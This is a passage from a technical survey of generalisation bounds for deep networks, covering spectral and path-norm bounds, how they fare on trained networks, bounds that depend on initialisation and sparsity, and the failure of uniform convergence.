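$$\frac{72\ln(n)\ln(2h)\,X\,\mathcal S(f)}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

With 50,000 examples and a 2,352-dimensional input as the widest layer, the complexity term is about $29\,X\,\mathcal S(f)/\gamma$. If the reference matrices are zero, the bound is vacuous for every choice of weights. The (2,1)-norm of a matrix is at least its spectral norm, so $\mathcal S(f)$ is at least the product of the spectral norms, and no training margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,X\,\mathcal S(f)$. If $\gamma$ is above this value, every training example counts as a mistake; otherwise, the complexity term is at least 20. Reference matrices close to the trained weights could reduce the term, but we would have to choose them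 before seeing the data.

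## How large the norm and margin bounds are on trained networks

With the constants from its proof and zero reference matrices, the spectrally normalised bound cannot fall below 1 for any choice of weights until the training set has about 60 million images. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) reports that defenders of such bounds usually reply that the constants are not the best possible, or that a bound is meant to show what generalisation depends on. Taking that reply seriously means testing more than the size of a bound.

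Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven properties that a good bound should have. The five that we can measure on trained networks amount to three tests:

- The bound should be below 1.
- Networks with larger generalisation gaps should have larger bounds.
- The bound should change with sample size, width and depth at about the same rate as the gap.

A bound can pass one test and fail another. A perfect bound multiplied by a million is vacuous, but it still ranks networks in the same order and its rates are unchanged. The VC bound shrinks as the sample grows, as it should, but it increases with width and depth even where the generalisation gap does not. The error on held-out test images does well on all three tests, but it doesn't explain why a network generalises.

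### Values on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, proved a path-norm bound for modern image networks and evaluated it on ResNet-18, which has $L = 18$ layers. The bound replaces the factor of $2^L$ in earlier bounds with about $\sqrt L$. For 1,268,355 ImageNet images, it limits the gap in cross-entropy (the loss that training usually minimises) to about 0.12 times the path norm. The training loss is between 1 and 2, so the bound is informative only if the path norm is below about 10.

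PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-18 has a path norm of $1.3\times10^{30}$, which gives a bound of about $1.6\times10^{29}$. For the classification error, the complexity term is about $2.3\times10^{29}/\gamma$, and Gonon and colleagues found no $\gamma$ that makes the bound informative. For the versions with 34 to 152 layers, the path norm exceeded the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold, about $3.4\times10^{38}$.

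The path norm is so large because the network has so many paths. If we square the product of weights along each path, add up the squares and take the square root, the result is only 250. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path norm can be that much larger only if the network has more than $10^{55}$ paths. The bound allows for an input that activates all of them at once, with no cancellation between positive and negative products.

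Networks can perform well with a much smaller path norm. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights of a ResNet-18 and retrained the rest. Each round reduced the path norm by between half an order and one order of magnitude, and for the first 11 rounds the smaller network was more accurate on test images than the original. After 19 rounds the path norm was about $10^{17}$, so the bound was still about $10^{16}$. Bounds that multiply the layers' largest absolute row sums are no tighter, because that product is never smaller than the path norm.

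*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) estimates how many examples a bound based on the product of Frobenius norms requires as depth increases. If every weight matrix preserves lengths in $r$ perpendicular directions and maps the rest to zero, the number grows like $r^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With $r=10$ and ten layers, $r^L$ is ten billion. *On Tighter Generalization Bound for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares Frobenius and spectral bounds on a simplified VGG19, a 19-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with filters of norm 1. The spectral bound was far smaller than the Frobenius bound. Networks whose Frobenius bound was equally small performed worse.

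The bounds are still vacuous for smaller networks and easier data. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied the best Rademacher bounds then available to ReLU networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and all were vacuous. They also note that bounds based on counting parameters become vacuous on MNIST with only 72 units in the first hidden layer, which then has 56,448 weights, almost as many as MNIST has training images.

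### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how the bounds change with the sample size. They trained fully connected networks with 5 layers and a width of 1,024 on MNIST samples of increasing size. They used a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. They then computed the two spectral bounds from the previous section for $\gamma=10$, using the initial weights as reference matrices and omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

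The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error drops by more than 60% and the bounds become almost five times as large.

The bounds contain the factor $1/\sqrt n$, but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, which leaves growth of $n^{0.5}$. The correction factor divides the distance of the weights from their initial values, which grew at least like $n^{0.4}$, by the spectral norms. If the five layers share the growth of the product equally, each spectral norm grows like $n^{0.2}$, and the correction adds another factor of $n^{0.2}$. The total is $n^{0.7}$, close to the measured rate.

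Other settings gave different rates:

| Setting | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | $n^{0.68}$ | $n^{-0.43}$ |
| Same networks, $\gamma$ equal to the median margin | $n^{0.48}$ | $n^{-0.43}$ |
| Width 128 | $n^{0.94}$ | not given |
| Width 2,000 | $n^{0.79}$ | not given |
| Batch size 32 | $n^{-0.23}$ | $n^{-0.44}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.066}$ | $n^{-0.35}$ |

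The bounds still grow when $\gamma$ is set to the median margin, an extreme choice that counts half the training examples as mistakes. With a batch size of 32, the bounds shrink, but only about half as fast as the error. For a fixed sample of 16,384 images, the bounds for the smallest batches were about 100 times as large as those for the largest, although the test error was slightly lower. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the noise in small-batch updates moves the weights further from their starting point.

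The distance from initialisation and the spectral norms also grew, at least like $n^{0.3}$, when Nagarajan and Kolter used the squared error, so the growth is not due only to the cross-entropy loss, which has no minimum at finite weights and so lets them keep growing. Measuring distance from a different reference point would not remove the growth either. They trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on independent samples, and the distance between the two solutions grew about as fast as the distance from initialisation. At least one of the two networks must be at least half that distance from any reference point fixed in advance.

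Growth with $n$ is a worse fault than size. A bound of 100 that fell like $n^{-0.43}$ would reach 1 with about 45,000 times as much data, or about 500 million times as much at the rate for batches of 32, and better constants could reduce these numbers. More data never brings a growing bound down to 1, and better constants cannot change that. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, also points out that growing bounds falsely imply that a network simply memorises the examples we add. In its demonstration, a two-layer network learned to separate two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, and three bounds increased with the sample size, including a Rademacher bound made for two-layer networks. The VC bound is large but does not grow with $n$, because the number of parameters stays the same.

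Not every norm grows on every network, however. Gonon and colleagues saw no clear trend with sample size in the path norm of ResNets; the norm seemed to depend more on how long training lasted. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that the trend can depend on the optimiser. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about $10^5$ and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm started at $10^5$ to $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three settings.

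The optimiser can affect how well a network generalises, so a measure of generalisation should perhaps respond to it. Zhang and Louis accept this but object to large changes in a measure when the test error stays the same. They also prove that such changes can occur even when the network's predictions stay the same. In networks whose normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights, an exponentially increasing learning rate can produce the same function at every step as a constant learning rate, but with much larger weights. Dividing by the margin cannot correct for this, because the two networks have the same outputs and therefore the same margins.

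### Ranking trained networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. They aimed to train every network to the same training loss of 0.01. They evaluated over 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks, including repeated runs and networks trained on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers.

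The first score is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of network pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks incorrectly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for guessing and $-1$ for a reversed ranking. A measure can get a good $\tau$ by tracking a single setting, and one based only on depth would score 0.362. The second score, $\Psi$, is therefore the average over all seven settings of $\tau$ among networks that differ only in that setting. The depth-only measure has a $\Psi$ of 0.11.

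| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Score when only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | $-0.537$ | $-0.434$ | $-0.908$ |
| Distance from initialisation | $-0.263$ | $-0.341$ | 0.526 |
| VC dimension | $-0.251$ | $-0.154$ | $-0.909$ |
| Norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 |
| Path norm (with squared weights) | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

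The spectral bound ranks about 77% of the pairs wrongly, and its score is negative for all seven settings. This correlation is strong and has the wrong sign, although *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) describes it as limited. Reversing the ranking would make it do better than the path norm, but most of its information comes from depth, and the theory gives no reason to reverse it.

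Dropout shows how the wrong sign can arise. More dropout usually reduces the generalisation gap, but in these networks it came with larger norms. Dropout and small batches both add noise to training, and in both cases the bound increases while the network generalises better. The sharpness measure in the last row depends on more than norms. It measures how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, raises the training error to 10%.

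Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a good average can hide complete failures. They compared 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in over 1.6 million rankings. Each comparison used two settings that differed in one respect, with ten training runs for each. They discarded differences in the gap that were within the noise. They then looked at each measure's worst case and found that every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction.

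This is a strict standard, because a measure fails it on a single bad pair among thousands. The results for individual settings are more informative. Most measures correctly followed changes in sample size, although some bounds based on Frobenius norms grew with sample size, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Norm-based measures were the best at following changes in the learning rate, but no measure was reliable for depth.

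Width is hard to test because it has little effect on the generalisation gap. Of 4,000 pairs of settings that differed only in width, 328 showed a change in the gap distinguishable from noise. A bound should therefore be almost constant in width, but the PAC-Bayesian spectral bound contains an explicit factor of $\sqrt h$. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier found that the distance of the weights from zero also grows at least like $\sqrt h$, while their distance from initialisation does not grow with width. Measuring distance from the initial weights therefore improves the scaling with width, but in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, this measure was worse at ranking networks than the plain norm.

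The two studies agree that the path norm does fairly well on average and that spectral measures do poorly, but they disagree about depth. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip on average, while the path norm scored 0.934 in the earlier study. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and the later ones did not, so the ranking of the measures depends on which networks one compares. The pretrained ResNets are also evidence against the path norm as a predictor of the effect of depth, since its squared-weight version rises from 250 for 18 layers to $8.9\times10^{10}$ for 152.

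A more recent study suggests that norms explain generalisation better when combined with sharpness. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, including the path norm and the product of spectral norms. It kept the two measures in each pair separate and counted how often a network that was lower on both than another still had the larger generalisation gap. Suitable pairs explained the gaps well across many, though not all, architectures, optimisers and data sets. The norm of the weights worked in some cases, such as stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. The most robust complexity measure was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which does not change when different weights produce the same function.

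## Sharper measures of the trained network

Most of the bounds so far use the weights' distance from zero, which includes the contribution of the random initial weights. In a wide network, those initial weights account for almost the entire norm. Kaiming initialisation, a common rule for ReLU networks, gives each weight in a layer with $d$ inputs a variance of $2/d$. Each unit's incoming weight vector then has a length of about $\sqrt2$, and the weights of $m$ units have a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt{2m}$, which is 724 for $m=262{,}144$.

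Training can change the output a lot while moving the weights very little. Suppose a network of width $m$ receives an input of length 1, every outgoing weight has size $1/\sqrt m$, and training moves each active unit's incoming weights by $1/\sqrt m$ in the most useful direction. If all units are active, the output changes by $m\cdot\frac1{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt m}=1$. The Frobenius distance between the old and new weights is also 1, whatever the width. Fitting many different inputs takes more movement, but Nagarajan and Kolter found that the distance still does not grow with width.

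For linear functions, the starting point $w^0$ has no effect on the complexity:

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w-w^0\|\le B}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\langle w,x_i\rangle=\mathbb E_\sigma\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\langle w^0,x_i\rangle+\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|v\|\le B}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\langle v,x_i\rangle.$$

The first term on the right averages to zero, so the bound $BX/\sqrt n$ still holds when $B$ limits the distance of $w$ from $w^0$ instead of the norm of $w$.

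### When the starting point matters

In *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023), Magen and Shamir showed that this does not carry over to matrices in general. They studied functions $x\mapsto f(Ux)$, where $f$ is a fixed function with Lipschitz constant 1 and the matrix $U$ lies within Frobenius distance $B$ of a starting matrix $U^0$. If $U^0=0$, the number of examples that brings the complexity down to $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the size of the matrix, but it is exponential in $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For linear functions, it is only of order $B^2/\varepsilon^2$.

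If $U^0$ is not zero, no number of examples is enough for matrices of every size. For any $k$, there are a function $f$ and a starting matrix $U^0$ with a spectral norm of only $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ such that the class with $B=1$ can fit every labelling of some $k$ points with a margin of $\varepsilon$. In this construction, $U^0x$ encodes which of the $k$ points $x$ is, $(U-U^0)x$ encodes the list of desired labels, and $f$ looks up the label for $x$ in that list.

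Such a class can still be learnable. Magen and Shamir give a version in which $f$ is convex, so stochastic gradient descent provably finds a nearly optimal matrix. For $B=1$, 100 examples are enough to bring the expected loss to within 0.1 of the best in the class, even though uniform convergence fails.

Ordinary two-layer networks avoid this problem because their activation function acts on each unit separately and so can't look up labels in this way. As before, let $u_j$ and $w_j$ be the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $j$, and let $u_j^0$ be the initial value of $u_j$. The rows of $U$ and $U^0$ are the vectors $u_j$ and $u_j^0$. For activation functions with $\phi(0)=0$, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a derivative whose own Lipschitz constant is $s$, Magen and Shamir prove a complexity bound of

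$$\tilde O\left(\frac{1+bX\big(B_0+(1+s)B(1+B_0X)\big)}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $b$ limits the length of $w$ and $B_0$ is the spectral norm of $U^0$. The width does not appear. However, the derivative of a ReLU jumps at zero, so no finite $s$ exists and the bound does not cover ReLU networks.

For ReLU networks with two layers, there was already a bound from 2018, in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*. With one output, it is of order

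$$\frac X{\sqrt n}\Big(\|w\|\,\|U^0\|_2+\|w\|\,\|U-U^0\|_F+\sqrt m\Big)$$

up to logarithmic factors. The paper reported that its complexity measure followed the test error as the width increased, within the range it tested. The proof sets separate limits for every unit, and the union bound over all these limits adds the term $\sqrt m$. For inputs of length 1, this term alone makes the bound vacuous once the network has more hidden units than training examples.

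### The path norm of the distance

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, published by Lei and Xie in April 2026, removes the $\sqrt m$ term and covers any Lipschitz activation function. It measures the distance from initialisation with a path norm,

$$K(f)=\sum_{j=1}^m|w_j|\,\|u_j-u_j^0\|.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $K(f)$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|U-U^0\|_F$. The two are equal if all outgoing weights have the same size and all units move equally far. If the weights have the same size but only one unit moves, $K(f)$ is smaller than this bound by a factor of $\sqrt m$, which is 512 for a width of 262,144.

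For networks with one output, $\|w\|\le b$ and $K(f)\le K$, and an activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, the complexity is at most

$$\frac bn\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(\langle u_j^0,x_i\rangle)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac Kn\Bigg((2+\sqrt5)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}+c_m\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^nx_ix_i^\top\Big\|_2^{1/2}\Bigg),$$

where $c_m$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{\ln m}$.

The proof splits each unit's output into its initial output $\phi(\langle u_j^0,x\rangle)$ and the change due to training. With the incoming weights fixed at their initial values, the network is linear in $w$, so the linear calculation gives the first term.

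The change is harder to handle. The proof for the standard path norm moved the length of $u_j$ outside the ReLU, but the length of $u_j-u_j^0$ can't be moved outside in this way. Lei and Xie instead divide the change in each unit's output by the distance the unit moved. The sum over signs is then at most $K$ times the largest sum that any one unit's divided change can achieve. To bound this largest sum, they treat units that moved little and units that moved further separately:

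1. For a cut-off $a$, group the units that moved further than $a$ by distance: between $a$ and $2a$, between $2a$ and $4a$, and so on. Within a group, replacing the actual distance with the smallest distance in the group costs at most a factor of 2. The divisor is now constant, so the contraction lemma applies. Taking the maximum over all units and groups adds the term with $c_m$.
2. For units that moved at most $a$, division is unnecessary. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their joint contribution to $\sqrt{5m}\,ab$ times $\frac1n(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2)^{1/2}$.
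3. Setting $a=K/(b\sqrt m)$ turns $\sqrt{5m}\,ab$ into $\sqrt5K$, which cancels the width.

Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output, in the class with $\|w\|\le b$ and $\|U-U^0\|_F\le B$. If $r_0$ is the length of the shortest initial vector $u_j^0$ and $B\ge r_0$, the complexity is at least

$$\frac{b(B-r_0)}{4\sqrt2\,n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac b{2\sqrt2\,n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(\langle u_j^0,x_i\rangle)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

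The first term comes from giving all the outgoing weight to the unit with the shortest initial vector and moving only that unit. The second comes from leaving every $u_j$ at its initial value and changing only $w$. The largest path norm in this class is $bB$, so when $B$ is well above $r_0$, the upper and lower bounds match up to a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln m}$.

The condition $B\ge r_0$ can be restrictive. Under Kaiming initialisation $r_0$ is a little below $\sqrt2$, whereas in the example at the start of this section a total movement of only 1 changed the output by 1. The lower bound also does not show that the upper bound is tight for networks with path norm well below $bB$, where the new measure is most useful.

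### A bound below 1 for 268 million weights

Lei and Xie computed their bound, with all constants, for two-layer ReLU networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST (13,007 training images) or airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 training images). They scaled every image to length 1 and varied the width from 64 units to $2^{18}=262{,}144$ on MNIST and $2^{17}$ on CIFAR-10. The widest network had about 268 million hidden-layer weights, more than 20,000 per training image.

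The bound on the gap stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. The earlier bounds in the comparison, including the VC bound, both spectral bounds and the bound based on the standard path norm, each exceeded 1 in at least one setting.

The path norm of the distance improves on the standard path norm because it is zero before training, when the standard path norm is already large. If the hidden weights have variance $2/d$ and the outgoing weights variance $2/m$, the standard path norm starts at about $1.6\sqrt m$. At the largest width this is about 817, which gives a bound of about 29 for the MNIST task. Each unit of the path norm of the distance adds between 0.08 and 0.28 to the new bound, depending on how similar the images are to one another.

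The term for the initial outputs grows like $\sqrt m$ under the more common form of Kaiming initialisation, which gives the hidden weights a variance of $2/d$. At the largest width on MNIST, the term would be about 0.68 if $\|w\|$ stays near its initial value of $\sqrt2$, and it would pass 1 at a width of about 570,000. Lei and Xie state that the term does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, which is true for a variant that uses a variance of $2/m$, provided the length of $w$ stays fixed.

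A bound below 1 on the gap also does not guarantee a bound below 1 on the error, because the error bound includes the training loss. To be useful, the error bound would have to be below 0.5, the error of guessing on these two tasks. The loss here is the ramp loss of width 1.

Training was also short, stopping once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Longer training could move the weights further and increase the bound. The networks had only two layers, and Lei and Xie leave deeper and convolutional networks to future work.

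For deep networks, Magen and Shamir prove a bound that uses only the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, and does not depend on width or depth. Unlike their two-layer bound, it uses the first layer's distance from zero. If the product of these norms is $M$, the bound needs $(M/\varepsilon)^{cM^2/\varepsilon^2}$ examples to guarantee a complexity of $\varepsilon$, for some constant $c$. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $10^{100c}$ examples.

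### Measuring activations and Jacobians

The product of spectral norms is how much a network would stretch an input if every layer stretched it as much as possible. Real inputs rarely line up with the most-stretched direction in every layer. We can measure how large the activations (the outputs of the hidden layers) are on the training images, but to prove a bound we also have to show that they are small on new images.

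Wei and Ma solved this problem in 2019 by changing the loss, a technique known as loss augmentation. In the version that Nong and Ledent use, each layer $l$ has a threshold $t_l$, and the new loss is the larger of the ramp loss and a penalty. The penalty rises from 0 to 1 as the length of any layer's activations goes from $t_l$ to $2t_l$. The new loss is never smaller than the ramp loss, so a bound on it also bounds the error. If all training activations stay below their thresholds, the two losses are equal on the training set.

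The change helps because the loss is 1 wherever activations far exceed their thresholds, so the cover no longer has to approximate the network accurately on those inputs. The bound can then use the largest measured activation entering layer $l$ in place of $X\|W_1\|_2\cdots\|W_{l-1}\|_2$. A union bound over thresholds lets us set them after training.

Activation sizes replace only the spectral norms of the layers before layer $l$. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, but its activations always have length 1. For the last layer, the activation length of 1 replaces the product of the nine earlier norms, which is 512. The first layer has no earlier norms to replace, and the product of the nine later norms is still 512.

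Wei and Ma also replaced the later norms with measurements of Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that describe how a small change in one layer affects a later one. A Jacobian depends on the input because the input determines which ReLUs are active. Its norm can therefore be much smaller than the product of the spectral norms.

Wei and Ma's later all-layer margin combines both measurements in one number. Unlike the ordinary margin, which depends only on the output, it allows small changes in every layer at once and measures the smallest combined change that causes a mistake. The size of each change is relative to the length of the layer's input. For a network with one output and small changes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives approximately

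$$\frac{y f(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^L\|J_l\|^2\,\|h_{l-1}\|^2}},$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the input to layer $l$ and $J_l$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the output of layer $l$. The all-layer margin is large if the network is confident and neither its activations nor its Jacobians are large. Wei and Ma's bounds improve as this margin grows, and they avoid the exponential dependence on depth that comes from multiplying spectral norms. They also designed a training method that increases the all-layer margin and reported better test accuracy.

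### Convolution, low rank and sparsity

Using the structure of the weight matrices can also tighten the bounds. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of an image. With $3\times3$ filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels, it has 73,728 weights. Written as an ordinary matrix acting on a $32\times32$ image, the same layer has about 8.6 billion entries. The matrix's Frobenius norm is about 32 times the filters' norm, because each filter appears 1,024 times. A bound that uses the norm of the filters avoids this factor.

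Convolution also helps when a bound uses measured activations, because each filter acts on only a small patch of the image at a time. If the activations are spread evenly, the Euclidean norm of a $3\times3$ patch is less than a tenth of the norm of the whole $32\times32$ image.

In a fully connected layer, training may produce a matrix with few nonzero entries or with low rank. Nong and Ledent (November 2026) prove a bound on the gap in the ramp loss that depends on the number of nonzero weights,

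$$\tilde O\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac Ln\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_0}+\frac L{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\Bigg),$$

where $\|W_l\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries of $W_l$. Ordinary parameter counting has the total number of weights in its place. The earlier bound of Ledent, Alves and Lei for low-rank networks has the larger of the layer's input and output widths times its rank. The best choice depends on the matrix, as three examples with 512 inputs and 512 outputs show:

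| Weight matrix | All entries | Nonzero entries | Width times rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 262,144 | 512 | 262,144 |
| Rank 1, no zero entries | 262,144 | 262,144 | 512 |
| Random | 262,144 | 262,144 | 262,144 |

But trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so Nong and Ledent also count small weights partially, using the sum of $|w|^p$ over all entries $w$ of a matrix, with $0<p\le1$. For example, a matrix with 10 entries of 1 and 990 entries of 0.001 has 1,000 nonzero entries, but the sum is about 41 for $p=0.5$ and 11 for $p=1$.

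The proof splits the entries of each matrix by absolute value at a threshold $\tau$. If the $p$th powers of these absolute values sum to $S$, at most $S/\tau^p$ entries have size at least $\tau$, so counting parameters works well for them. There may be many smaller entries, but a matrix with $N$ entries of size below $\tau$ has Frobenius norm at most $\tau\sqrt N$, so a norm-based cover works well for those. The proof then chooses $\tau$ to balance the two parts.

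For a deep network with the same $p$ in every layer, the resulting bound on the gap is

$$\tilde O\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac Ln}\;\gamma^{-\frac p{p+2}}\Bigg(\sum_{l=1}^L\Big[X\,D_l\,\|W_l\|_p\prod_{k\ne l}\|W_k\|_2\Big]^{\frac{2p}{3p+2}}\Bigg)^{\frac{3p+2}{2p+4}}\Bigg)$$

plus a term of order $L/\sqrt n$. Here $\|W_l\|_p$ is the sum for layer $l$ raised to the power $1/p$, and $D_l$ is a factor that depends on the layer's dimensions. Multiplying out the exponents shows that the product of spectral norms enters the bound only to the power $p/(p+2)$. A product of one million contributes a factor of 100 for $p=1$ and about 16 for $p=0.5$. As $p$ goes to zero, the factor approaches 1 and the bound becomes the count of nonzero weights, up to constants and logarithms. The guarantee covers all values of $p$ at once, so we can choose the best value for each layer after training.

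Nong and Ledent compared the bounds on CIFAR-10 networks with three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers of width 400, 600, 800 or 1,000. The sparse and low-rank bounds were both much smaller than the parameter-counting bound, and the new bound increased more slowly with width. Adding measured activations made larger values of $p$ optimal, which means the norm-based part had become more competitive.

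These comparisons leave out logarithmic factors, and the bounds are still far above 1. Before constants and logarithms, the three square matrices between the fully connected layers alone contribute 8.8 to the parameter-counting bound at width 400 and 22 at width 1,000. The sparse bound, also without constants and logarithms, would fall below 1 for an eight-layer network only if the network had fewer than 6,250 nonzero weights. With the constants from the proof, the convolutional bound with measured activations is at least 22 for 50,000 examples, whatever the weights, and can't fall below 1 with fewer than about 39 million examples.

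The experiment also provides little evidence about sparsity in ordinary training, because Nong and Ledent added a penalty on the sum of $|w|^{0.5}$ that pushes weights towards zero. They state that their bounds are still vacuous for large, deep networks at realistic scale, and that every uniform convergence bound has this limitation unless it uses a data-dependent prior.

Sparse activations can tighten a bound even when the weights are dense. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent) describes a result of Muthukumar and Sulam that replaces the factor $\sqrt h$ in the PAC-Bayesian spectral bound with the square root of the largest number of active units in any layer. If at most 50 of 512 units are active, this factor falls from 22.6 to 7.1. The bound still contains a product of norms, but each norm covers only the active part of a weight matrix.

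### A claim for convolutional networks

*On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) reports Rademacher bounds below 1 for convolutional networks that classify MNIST images into a few classes. It also claims that the complexity does not depend on depth for networks with ReLU, sigmoid and several other activation functions.

Here, independence of depth means that the bound has no separate factor such as $2^L$ or $\sqrt L$, but the layer norms still multiply. In Truong's lemma for linear layers, each layer multiplies the complexity by its largest absolute row sum, which is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit. In a $3\times3$ convolution with 64 input channels, each output combines 576 weights. Under Kaiming initialisation, their absolute values add up to about 27, so ten such layers would multiply the complexity by about $2\times10^{14}$.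 A small bound therefore requires a shallow network or row sums close to 1.

The lemma for ReLUs avoids the usual factor of 2 by writing $\max\{h,0\}$ as $(h+|h|)/2$, but it bounds the complexity by that of a larger class, which contains $|h|$ as well as every original function $h$. This makes the next layer down harder to handle. If $h=Wg$, the lemma for linear layers can remove $W$ from $Wg$ but not from $|Wg|$, so the absolute values need a further argument or assumption. They can't be ignored in general, because the three-point example of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro shows that a ReLU layer can increase the complexity even if the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 1.

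### Results on the three tests

The refinements do differently on the three tests from the previous section, and much of the evidence is missing:

| Refinement | Below 1 | Ranking networks by gap | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance, two layers | Not when width exceeds sample size | Followed test error as width grew, in the range tested | Explicit $\sqrt m$ term |
| Path norm of the distance, two layers | Yes for the gap, on two binary tasks | Not tested | Little growth with width; sample size not tested |
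| Measured Jacobians, all-layer margin | Not for large, deep networks | Not in the large comparisons | No exponential factor in depth |
| Sparsity and low rank | No | Not tested | Slower growth with width than parameter counting |
| Truong's convolutional bound | Reported for MNIST with few classes | Not established | No separate depth factor claimed, but norms multiply |

The path norm of the distance could also grow with sample size. If it grew like $n^{0.4}$, the minimum rate that Nagarajan and Kolter found for the plain distance, its contribution to the bound would shrink only like $n^{-0.1}$, and ten times as much data would reduce that contribution by about 21%. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the plain distance ranked networks less accurately than guessing would. Nobody has yet run a comparison of that size with the path norm of the distance.

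## A proof that uniform convergence can fail even on the functions training finds

A limit on the norms of the weights admits many networks that training would never return. Better measures exclude more of them, but even excluding all of them does not guarantee a small bound. Nagarajan and Kolter gave examples in which uniform convergence gives a vacuous bound even when the class contains only the functions that training does return, although every one of those functions can have a true error close to zero.

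### The smallest class that still gives a bound

Let $f_S$ be the function that the algorithm returns on the sample $S$, with any other randomness, such as the initial weights, held fixed. As Locus Lab explains, the class must contain the functions that training returns on nearly all samples. A class containing only one function would have a very small bound, but training on a different sample would return a different function, which the bound would not cover.

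A bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ may ignore a set of unusual samples with total probability $\delta$. Let $\mathcal T$ be the set of samples that remain. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound keeps only the functions learned on samples in $\mathcal T$, and uses the most favourable choice of $\mathcal T$:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}(n,\delta)=\min_{\mathcal T:\,P(S\in\mathcal T)\ge1-\delta}\ \sup_{S\in\mathcal T}\ \sup_{\tilde S\in\mathcal T}\big|\mathrm{err}(f_{\tilde S})-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f_{\tilde S})\big|.$$

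Nobody could compute this number in practice, because doing so requires knowing the data distribution and the result of training on every possible sample. It serves as a benchmark because any two-sided uniform convergence bound for the same algorithm and $\delta$ must be at least as large.

The algorithm trains on $\tilde S$, but the formula measures the learned function's error on a second sample, $S$. The generalisation gap concerns only the case $S=\tilde S$, whereas the proof uses pairs in which the two samples differ.

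### A linear classifier that memorises noise

In the simplest example, each input has a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than the sample size $n$. The signal is $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise $\xi$ is independent of the label. It consists of $D$ independent Gaussian values with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32.

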